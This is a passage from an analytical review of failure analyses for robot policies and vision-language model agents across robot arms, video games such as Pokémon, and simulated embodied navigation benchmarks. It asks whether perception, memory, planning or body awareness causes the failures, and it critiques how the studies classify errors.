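The real-robot results are less encouraging. When the experimenters hid the target from the fixed camera but left it visible to the wrist camera, π0.5's successes fell from ten in ten trials to three on the pick-and-place task, and from ten to none on the simpler task. The policy evidently did not make good use of the wrist camera's view. With only ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but a fall from ten to none is too large to attribute to chance.

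These results seem to conflict both with the high scores in simulation when the target was covered and with *LIBERO-MOR*, where occlusion was the most damaging disturbance, possibly because the tests hide different parts of the scene. A patch that hides only the target leaves the gripper visible, and in *LIBERO-VPro* covering the gripper did much more harm than covering the target. A claim that a policy is robust to occlusion therefore means little unless the tester says what was hidden, when, and from which camera.

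If every camera loses sight of an object, the robot has to remember it. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) used simulated tasks in which pressing a button erases visual evidence that the robot will need later. A policy without memory succeeded in 11.3% of trials, while a version with memory succeeded in over 99%. *MemoryVAM* (2026) tested a policy with memory in a shell game on a real robot, and it succeeded 75% of the time. A better detector would not have helped the policies without memory, just as it would not have helped the CoinRun agent with the hidden buzzsaw.

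### Loops and slipping grasps on a cheap robot

Real robots can also fail in familiar scenes. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested three VLAs and an older type of imitation policy, ACT, on the SO-101, an inexpensive tabletop arm with imprecise motors. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each of four tasks, for 320 trials in total. π0.5 had the highest success rate, 56.25%, and SmolVLA, a small model, had the lowest, 32.5%.

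Of the 181 failed trials, 171 involved an unstable grasp and 171 a repetition loop, in which the robot repeated a movement without making progress. In 130, the robot's actions did not match the actual stage of the task, such as when it tried to carry an object it had failed to pick up. Yu and Qiu call this "state mismatch". It occurred in 46% of π0.5's failures and 98% of ACT's.

Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure. This is probably right about the grasps, but the labels don't show which problem came first. Although the paper says each failed trial received one main label, its counts overlap heavily. A bad grasp may cause a loop if the object slips, the scene looks much as it did before, and a policy with no memory of the attempt repeats the movement. State mismatch is the closest of these labels to a perception error, but it might also cover a robot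 that detects its hand is empty and continues anyway.

Only 3 of 80 trials succeeded in the colour-sorting task, where the robot had to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others. This task should have been the best test of perception, but nearly all of the failures included unstable grasps, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the robots could pick out the pink block. The study also did not test changes to the camera, lighting or background.

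*Leap-VLA* (2026) shows three types of failure in a single policy. When the instruction changed, the robot went back to the task it had trained on. When the table was dark, it handled a distractor bowl instead of the right one. On an unchanged task, the bottle slipped from its grasp. Better training data might help with all three, but each would need different data.

### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

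The simplest proposed remedy is to train on more varied scenes. Fei and colleagues tried this with over 20,000 successful demonstrations that varied the same kinds of factors as their tests. OpenVLA-OFT's overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but the gains were uneven. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

The improvement did not carry over to *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus data averaged 59.2% when the experimenters changed the scene before the run, against 59.3% for a similar version without that data. When they changed it during the run, the scores were 63.8% and 64.3%. Both versions scored zero on the Goal tasks with a changed camera. These results suggest that the model learned to handle the variations in its training data more than variation in general. They don't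 refute the original result, because the two tests move the camera differently and differ in many other ways.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also trained π0.5 on its own demonstrations, ten for each of eight tasks, and tested it on different tasks. Success with an obstacle in the robot's path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, and with a moved target from 61.9% to 68.8%. Going round an obstacle may transfer easily between tasks, while a new camera position changes how every point in the picture relates to the robot's hand.

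These datasets may have been too small. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. The model beat the best earlier one by 15.2 percentage points in tests with changed textures, which is good evidence that scale helps. But it succeeded in only 57.4% of trials on RoboCasa365, a demanding set of simulated household tasks. The failures have many possible causes, so this figure does not measure how often scene changes cause them.

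The amount of training data may matter less than which things vary independently in it. If every picture of a certain table comes with the instruction to pick up the tomato sauce, a million more such pictures will not teach the robot to respond to "BBQ sauce". Demonstrations that pair the same scene with instructions to pick up different objects would, just as CoinRun agents learned to pursue the coin once it no longer always lay at the end of the level. However, a manufacturer can't vary everything, and combinations of changes can cause further failures. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, five models that each succeeded at least 69% of the time under certain single changes succeeded in only 9% to 13% of trials when two or three of those changes occurred together.

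## Vision-language models as players and robot controllers, 2024 to 2026

Unlike most robot policies trained end to end, a vision-language model can put what it detects into words. Developers often instruct the model to describe the picture before it chooses an action, and in a simulator they can check each description against the true scene. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write down at every turn what is visible, what has gone wrong so far and what it plans to do. If the description omits the cup that the robot should pick up, the most likely fault is a missed detection. If the description is right but the action is wrong, the most likely cause is the policy.

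However, a model's description may not be what guides its action. Idefics3, for example, named the wrong obstacle and still steered past the real one. *VideoGameBench* (2025), which has models play popular video games from the raw screen, reports the opposite case, in which the description was right but the actions were not. In *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, every model noted that the door out of the first room was at the bottom of the screen, but then repeatedly pressed "down" wherever the character was standing.

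*VideoGameBench* treats this as a gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but the models may also have misjudged where the character stood relative to the door. Printing the character's true position beside the picture would show which explanation is right. If a model then walked round to the door, its earlier error was in judging position, whereas if it kept pressing "down", the fault was in its policy.

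### Pokémon with and without help

In early 2025, an Anthropic employee began livestreaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to play the 1996 role-playing game *Pokémon Red*. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that on the second attempt the model got through the maze of Mt. Moon and reached Vermilion City with two badges, but still rates the model's play below a six-year-old's.

Claude handled the game's text well, including its battles, but often misread the map. David Hershey, the Anthropic engineer behind the project, said that Claude was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all" and that it tried to walk into walls, according to Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Hershey let Claude read the game's memory so that misreading the screen would confuse it less. According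 to *the blackout strategy*, Claude also had marks on the screenshot showing where the character could walk, and a command that moved the character automatically to chosen coordinates.

These aids amount to a partial ground-truth substitution, because they gave Claude its true position and showed it where it could walk, but Claude had to work out the rest of the scene from the picture. It still got stuck, so misjudging its location cannot have been the whole problem.

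*Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the same game and found that Claude used the navigation command badly because it didn't know which tile was which. It then let the models attach permanent labels to map coordinates and showed them the labels both as text and on the screenshot. The benefit was immediate but marginal. For instance, Claude stopped forgetting that it had already passed the Pokémon Center. Labels help with both memory and vision, so the improvement doesn't show which had been weaker.

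Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, and Claude finished *Pokémon Red* after more than a year of attempts with successive models. *on getting unstuck* attributes Claude's success to better tools and gradual gains in memory, spatial reasoning and the ability to avoid tunnel vision. Because the models and tools changed together, the result does not isolate the effect of better visual perception.

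Anthropic later showcased a run in which Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen alone. Under similar conditions, the best earlier models completed 0.48% of *VideoGameBench* and no more than 0.9% of *Pokémon Crystal*, according to *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, which also examined nine open-source programs that let language models play Pokémon. It found that some of those advertised as using only the screen still read the character's coordinates from the game's memory. An agent that receives its coordinates can know where it is even if it misreads every wall, so claims about its vision are weak evidence until someone has checked its inputs.

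### How well models read a game screen

An experimenter can measure how much performance an agent loses by relying on vision by giving the same model the same situations once as images and once as accurate text. The household experiment with GPT-5.2 came close to this by comparing true object lists with lists that another model had made from images. Recent work on games has mostly checked how accurately a model reads the screen, or sorted its failures by cause.

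In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a model adapted to Pac-Man transcribed each of 24 screenshots into a grid of 525 cells three times. It got 37,797 of the 37,800 cells right, misreading two boundary walls as empty space and one ghost as the door of the ghosts' house. But all the screenshots came from one familiar maze, and on an unseen family of images, two related versions got only 50 and 51 of 64 transcriptions right.

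Counting every cell equally also hides the errors that matter most. A model that missed all four of the game's usual ghosts would soon die in the game, but it would still read more than 99% of the cells correctly.

*AtariBench* (2026) attributes most of GPT-5.4's failures to perception in a broad sense. Another vision-language model classified 100 turns in which GPT-5.4 had failed. In 66, GPT-5.4 had misjudged the state of the game, such as where things were. In 15, it had planned badly from a substantially correct estimate of the state. The remaining 19 failures had other causes.

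Half the turns came from GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting and half with a high one. With more reasoning, state errors rose from 58% to 74% of failures, while planning errors fell from 24% to 6%. The share of state errors can rise because the model makes fewer errors of other kinds, even if its perception is no worse. For example, if the model made 58 state errors at either setting, they would be part of 100 failures at the low setting, 24 of them in planning, and about 78 failures at the high setting, about 5 of them in planning.

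A rare misreading can also ruin all the work that depends on it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), models wrote code to extract a game's state from an image, then a second stage of code to use that state. In Doodle Jump, GLM-4.6V's first stage was 85% accurate, but its second stage scored zero because the first failed on game-over screens and passed an empty state to the code after it. Someone who looked only at where the program crashed would have blamed the second stage.

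Models sometimes also invent objects and events. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (2026) tested older models on point-and-click puzzles. Qwen2.5 sometimes mistook fans for windmills and candles for a red button, and one model reported using an object it had never touched. Comparing such a report with the game's log immediately shows that it is false.

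Other mistakes are harder to diagnose. Agents in *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) tried to walk into background scenery and ignored the edges of small props. The paper classifies the prop mistakes as "visual-perception and action-control errors", which leaves open whether the agent's perception or its control needs fixing.

### A body to steer

*HumanCLAW*, in which models steer a simulated human body through houses, is the most detailed attempt to separate these faults. Li and colleagues wanted a failure to reflect the model's decision rather than clumsy legs, so each half-second of movement goes through these steps:

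1. The model receives the view from the body's own camera and a text history of its recent descriptions and actions.
2. It lists the visible objects from left to right with their approximate distances, and states whether the target is visible and whether anything is in the way.
3. It chooses one movement, such as walking a short distance, turning by some angle or sitting down.
4. A checker asks a few short questions about the current picture, such as whether the path is clear, and can replace the movement.
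5. A motion generator carries out the movement in a simulator where walls block the body and small furniture gets knocked about, but the body never loses its balance.

The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 houses. In 621, the model must find and walk up to a chair, a potted plant or a television. In the other 597, the target is a bed, couch or toilet, and the model must also sit on it. The best model's full success rate of 16.8% covers only those 597 episodes, or about 100 successes.

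Li and colleagues tested nine models. They counted a target as in view if it ever covered at least 100 pixels of a 512 by 512 image, and as found if the model also mentioned it in its own description while it was in view. They counted a target as reached if the model stopped within 20 centimetres of it.

| Model | Target in view | In view and acknowledged | Reached | Sat on (597 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
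| Gemini-3.1 | 69.9% | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.7% | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 66.4% | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2% | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8% | 51.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.1% | 46.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.0% | 44.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude-4.8 | 55.7% | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 37.8% | 13.5% | 0.0% |

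A program then replayed every failed episode and gave it one cause, using fixed rules. These are the causes at each stage, for all nine models together:

| Stage that failed | Main causes |
|---|---|
| Finding the target | Ineffective exploration 38%; in view but never acknowledged 23%; ineffective movements 12%; came near without turning to look 10%; stuck against something 9% |
| Reaching it | Stopped too far away 30%; arrived but carried on 20%; turned away and lost it 16%; stuck against something 14%; ineffective movements 10%; claimed to see it when it was out of view 9% |
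| Sitting on it | Sat on thin air 58%; never tried to sit 19%; sat on the wrong thing 14%; sat down, then moved off 9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that perception matters but is not the bottleneck. They argue that the models lack awareness of their own body: where it is, whether it has arrived and whether it has hit something.

### In view but not acknowledged

The table supports this conclusion for Gemini-3.1, which acknowledged the target in 93% of the episodes where it came into view. Claude-4.8 did so in only 59%. The target had been in view in about a third of the episodes where Claude-4.8 failed to find it, compared with a seventh for Gemini-3.1 and 23% overall.

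If Claude-4.8 had acknowledged every target that came into view, it would have found 55.7% of targets instead of 32.6%. If it had still reached about 26% of the targets it found, it would have reached the target in 14.7% of episodes instead of 8.6%. Perception was therefore a serious weakness of this model, but even perfect recognition would have left it far behind Gemini-3.1.

Exploration causes more of the failures than recognition does, but the gap is smaller than Li and colleagues suggest in their text. They write that the target never came into view in about half of all episodes, but the average in their table is 39%. Counting every cause, the models failed to find the target in roughly half of the episodes.

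The measure of recognition is also crude. A hundred pixels is only a 10-by-10 square, which might be the corner of a couch behind a door, so some of the misses are excusable. A model also needed to acknowledge the object only once in up to 100 steps, so one that overlooked a couch in 19 pictures and mentioned it in the twentieth would count as having found it. So would a model that claimed to see a couch in every picture. Counting misses and false claims in each picture would be a fairer test. It should cover obstacles too, since the models often walked into things that were in plain view.

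### Is losing track of one's body a perception error?

Losing track of one's own body can count as a perception error, since the body's position is part of the true state. Li and colleagues label 9% of failures to reach the target as perception errors. Adding the cases where the agent stopped too far away, carried on after arriving or got stuck raises the share to 73%.

That is an upper limit, because the program infers the cause from behaviour. It labels a model as unaware of its arrival whenever the body came within 20 centimetres of the target and never stopped, whatever distance the model had output. A model that output "couch, 0.1 metres" and kept walking would therefore be labelled unaware, although it made a policy error. Since the models output distances at every step, comparing these with the true distances could separate perception errors from policy errors.

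The models may also have lacked the necessary information. They received no signal from the body's joints or skin, and in the standard set-up they received only the current image. Li and colleagues accept that the models may have lacked a contact signal rather than the capacity for awareness. If a leg is caught on a low table outside the camera's view, better recognition would not reveal it. A careful observer could still infer the problem from the history of images and actions, because a view that stays the same after several attempted steps forward means that the body isn't moving.

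An experiment with the checker suggests that the picture often contained the answer. On 100 episodes, removing the checker cut the rate at which Gemma-4-31B reached the target from 27% to 2%, but the rate at which it found the target fell only from 58% to 51%. The checker looks at the current picture afresh, while the model chooses its movements with a growing text history. Li and colleagues noticed that the model's spatial judgement got worse as this history grew, until it might claim to have reached an object that was still far away.

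In those cases the estimate was wrong even though the picture was adequate. These are perception errors in the broad sense, but sharper vision wouldn't fix them. Extra pictures didn't help much either. Adding one earlier picture raised the rate of reaching the target to 31%, and keeping ten lowered it to 13%.

The checker can replace the model's movement as well as correct its estimate, so removing the checker does not isolate errors in the estimate. A better test would add the body's true distance from the target, and any contact, to the text given to the model and let the model choose the movement. If the model then stopped in the right place, its estimate had been at fault.

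### Better planning leaves perception to blame

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) test household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their agent first explores and writes down the facts it needs, such as "the apple is in the fridge". A language model then plans from this list. Meanwhile, a program blocks any action whose preconditions don't hold and searches the remaining plans for one that achieves the goal.

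Averaged over three sizes of the model Qwen3.5, the list of facts was wrong or incomplete in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. In a typical case, a fork blended into a tabletop. Another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had gathered a usable list. Perception errors therefore caused all of the remaining failures in VirtualHome and about four fifths of those in ALFWorld.

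However, perception failed in fewer than one task in twenty. It caused most of the failures because Albinhassan and colleagues had already fixed the planning. Working from the same lists, the largest model succeeded in only 59.0% of VirtualHome tasks and 16.9% of ALFWorld tasks when it planned by ordinary reasoning, compared with 99.0% and 95.5% when it used the constraints and the search. This comparison is the converse of ground-truth substitution because it holds the estimate fixed and improves the policy. It shows that planning had been a much larger problem than perception.

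The agent also had no body to lose track of and could ask the simulator to take it to the fridge, so the faults that dominated *HumanCLAW* could hardly occur.

*ERA* used GPT-4o to write scene descriptions for its training data, but GPT-4o often described the scene wrongly in tasks that required direct control of a robot arm, where precise positions matter. For those tasks, *ERA* took the descriptions from the simulator's records instead. With these descriptions and added reasoning, its small model's success rate on unseen kinds of arm task rose from 7.3% to 26.1%, before any practice by trial and error. In household tasks made up of ready-made actions, where GPT-4o had written the descriptions, the rate rose from 32% to 37%. The contrast fits the idea that perception matters more when the agent controls its own movements. But the new data also taught reflection and planning, so the larger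 gain can't be attributed to accurate descriptions alone.

In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models shuffled pictures from a household task and asked them to order the pictures to match a list of actions. Of GPT-5's errors, 43.9% were hallucinations (changes that had not happened) and 37.1% were omissions (real changes that the answer left out). Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on what usually happens instead of what the pictures show.

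The labels should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers inferred the changes from the order in which GPT-5 placed the pictures, not from its descriptions of them. For example, a robot might open a drawer and then take out a cup. If the model swaps the two resulting pictures, its first step implies that the drawer opened and the cup was removed at the same time. This counts as a hallucinated removal of the cup, although the model may have perceived both pictures correctly and only confused their order.

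Changing how realistic the images looked did not significantly affect GPT-5 mini's performance, which counts against poor image quality as the cause. However, very wide camera angles significantly worsened it, so the model's vision did have weaknesses.

### How the categories decide the answer

These analyses differ in what they count as perception, and the most important difference is how they classify an agent's wrong estimate of its own position.

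| Analysis | What counts as perception | Where a misjudged own position goes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *HumanCLAW* | Not acknowledging a visible target, or claiming to see an absent one | Body awareness | 23% of failures to find, 9% of failures to reach |
| *AtariBench* | Any wrong estimate of the game's state | Perception | 66 of 100 failed turns |
| Albinhassan and colleagues | A missing or wrong fact in the list used for planning | Hardly arises | 2.3% and 4.5% of all tasks |
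| *ERA* | A scene description that disagrees with the simulator | No separate category | GPT-4o often wrong in arm control |
| Chen and colleagues, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | Wrong object labels or boxes, if correcting them rescues the run | Probably planning | 26% to 31% of attributed failures |

The last row comes from the navigation study that swapped in an expert's output for each ability. The study's perception test compares only object labels and the boxes around them, while its planning test compares the agent's intended route with the expert's. An agent that labelled every object correctly but misjudged its own position would probably fail the planning test. The study's search also covers all four abilities by design, which partly explains shares near a quarter.

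Choosing the earliest error as the cause has a similar effect. Perception comes before planning at each step, so when correcting either would have prevented the failure, this rule tends to blame perception. That is fine for finding the first thing to repair, but it is a poor basis for claiming that perception is what holds these agents back.

### Eighteen failures by Opus 5.5

Newer models navigate much better. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models a single camera and four commands (forward, left, right and stop), then had them follow written directions through simulated buildings. On 100 episodes, GPT-5.5 succeeded 46.0% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 75.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 82.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 83.0% and a human tester 94%. On a second set of directions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 89% of the time and the tester 83%.

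This is strong evidence of progress, since the models had no map and no separate detector. It doesn't show that they have learned to keep track of a body, because stopping within 3 metres of the goal counted as success, whereas the limit in *HumanCLAW* was 20 centimetres.

Zhou and colleagues had a separate copy of Opus 5.5 examine the 18 episodes that Opus 5.5 failed in one run, and no person independently checked its work. The copy first diagnosed each failure from the text record alone, then compared its diagnosis with the pictures frame by frame. After this comparison, it changed the category of two failures and refined its explanation of the other 16, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's written account by itself.

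In seven of the 18 failures, the agent chose the wrong object or turning. In five, it followed a mostly correct route but stopped in the wrong place. In four, it kept searching farther away instead of returning to an earlier choice. In the last two, it didn't notice that something was blocking its way. The correct alternative was in view at some point in 14 of the 18 failures.

That figure doesn't rule out perception errors, because "in view" means only that the right doorway was somewhere in the picture, and the agent may not have registered it. *HumanCLAW*'s comparison with the agent's own descriptions would help distinguish doorways that the agent mentioned and then ignored from those it never mentioned.

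One episode shows how much the classification of an error depends on the question used to diagnose it. The directions mentioned "the glass info panes". Opus 5.5 mistook the first glass display case it passed for these panes, walked to the end of it and faced the doorway it should have gone through. It then turned back to the case and stopped, 9.5 metres from the goal. Stopping there would have been correct if the case had been the right object, so this looks like a perception error.

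But Opus 5.5 wasn't sure. It did not claim success in its closing message, and it had 444 of its 500 moves left. Checking the next room would have taken very few of them, so stopping was also a policy error, given its doubts. Many of the other failures also involved this error. In 15 of the 18, the agent said in its closing message that it could not confirm its arrival, yet it turned back in only three. A rule that makes the agent look again whenever it is unsure might prevent some of these failures without improving its vision, although successful runs may contain just as many doubts.

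Some apparent failures were not the agent's fault. When Opus 5.5 had to find a named type of object, the target was judged to be visible in 39 of its 63 failures in the same kind of audit. In one, it stopped in front of a television that was missing from the benchmark's list of correct answers. Counting every stop with the target in sight raised its score on one set of 100 searches from 80% to 92%. The agent may not have walked up to every target it could see, so the true score is probably between the two.

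Zhou and colleagues also ran 31 trials on a four-legged robot, mostly with Claude Fable 5. The agent succeeded in all eight trials that asked it to act on a condition or report what it found. It failed both trials that required counting objects across several views, and succeeded in only three of the six that involved doorways. In some doorway trials, it turned too early and wedged the robot's rear in the door frame. Better image recognition would not have helped, because the rear is behind the camera. The agent needed a contact sensor or had to remember the length of the robot's body.
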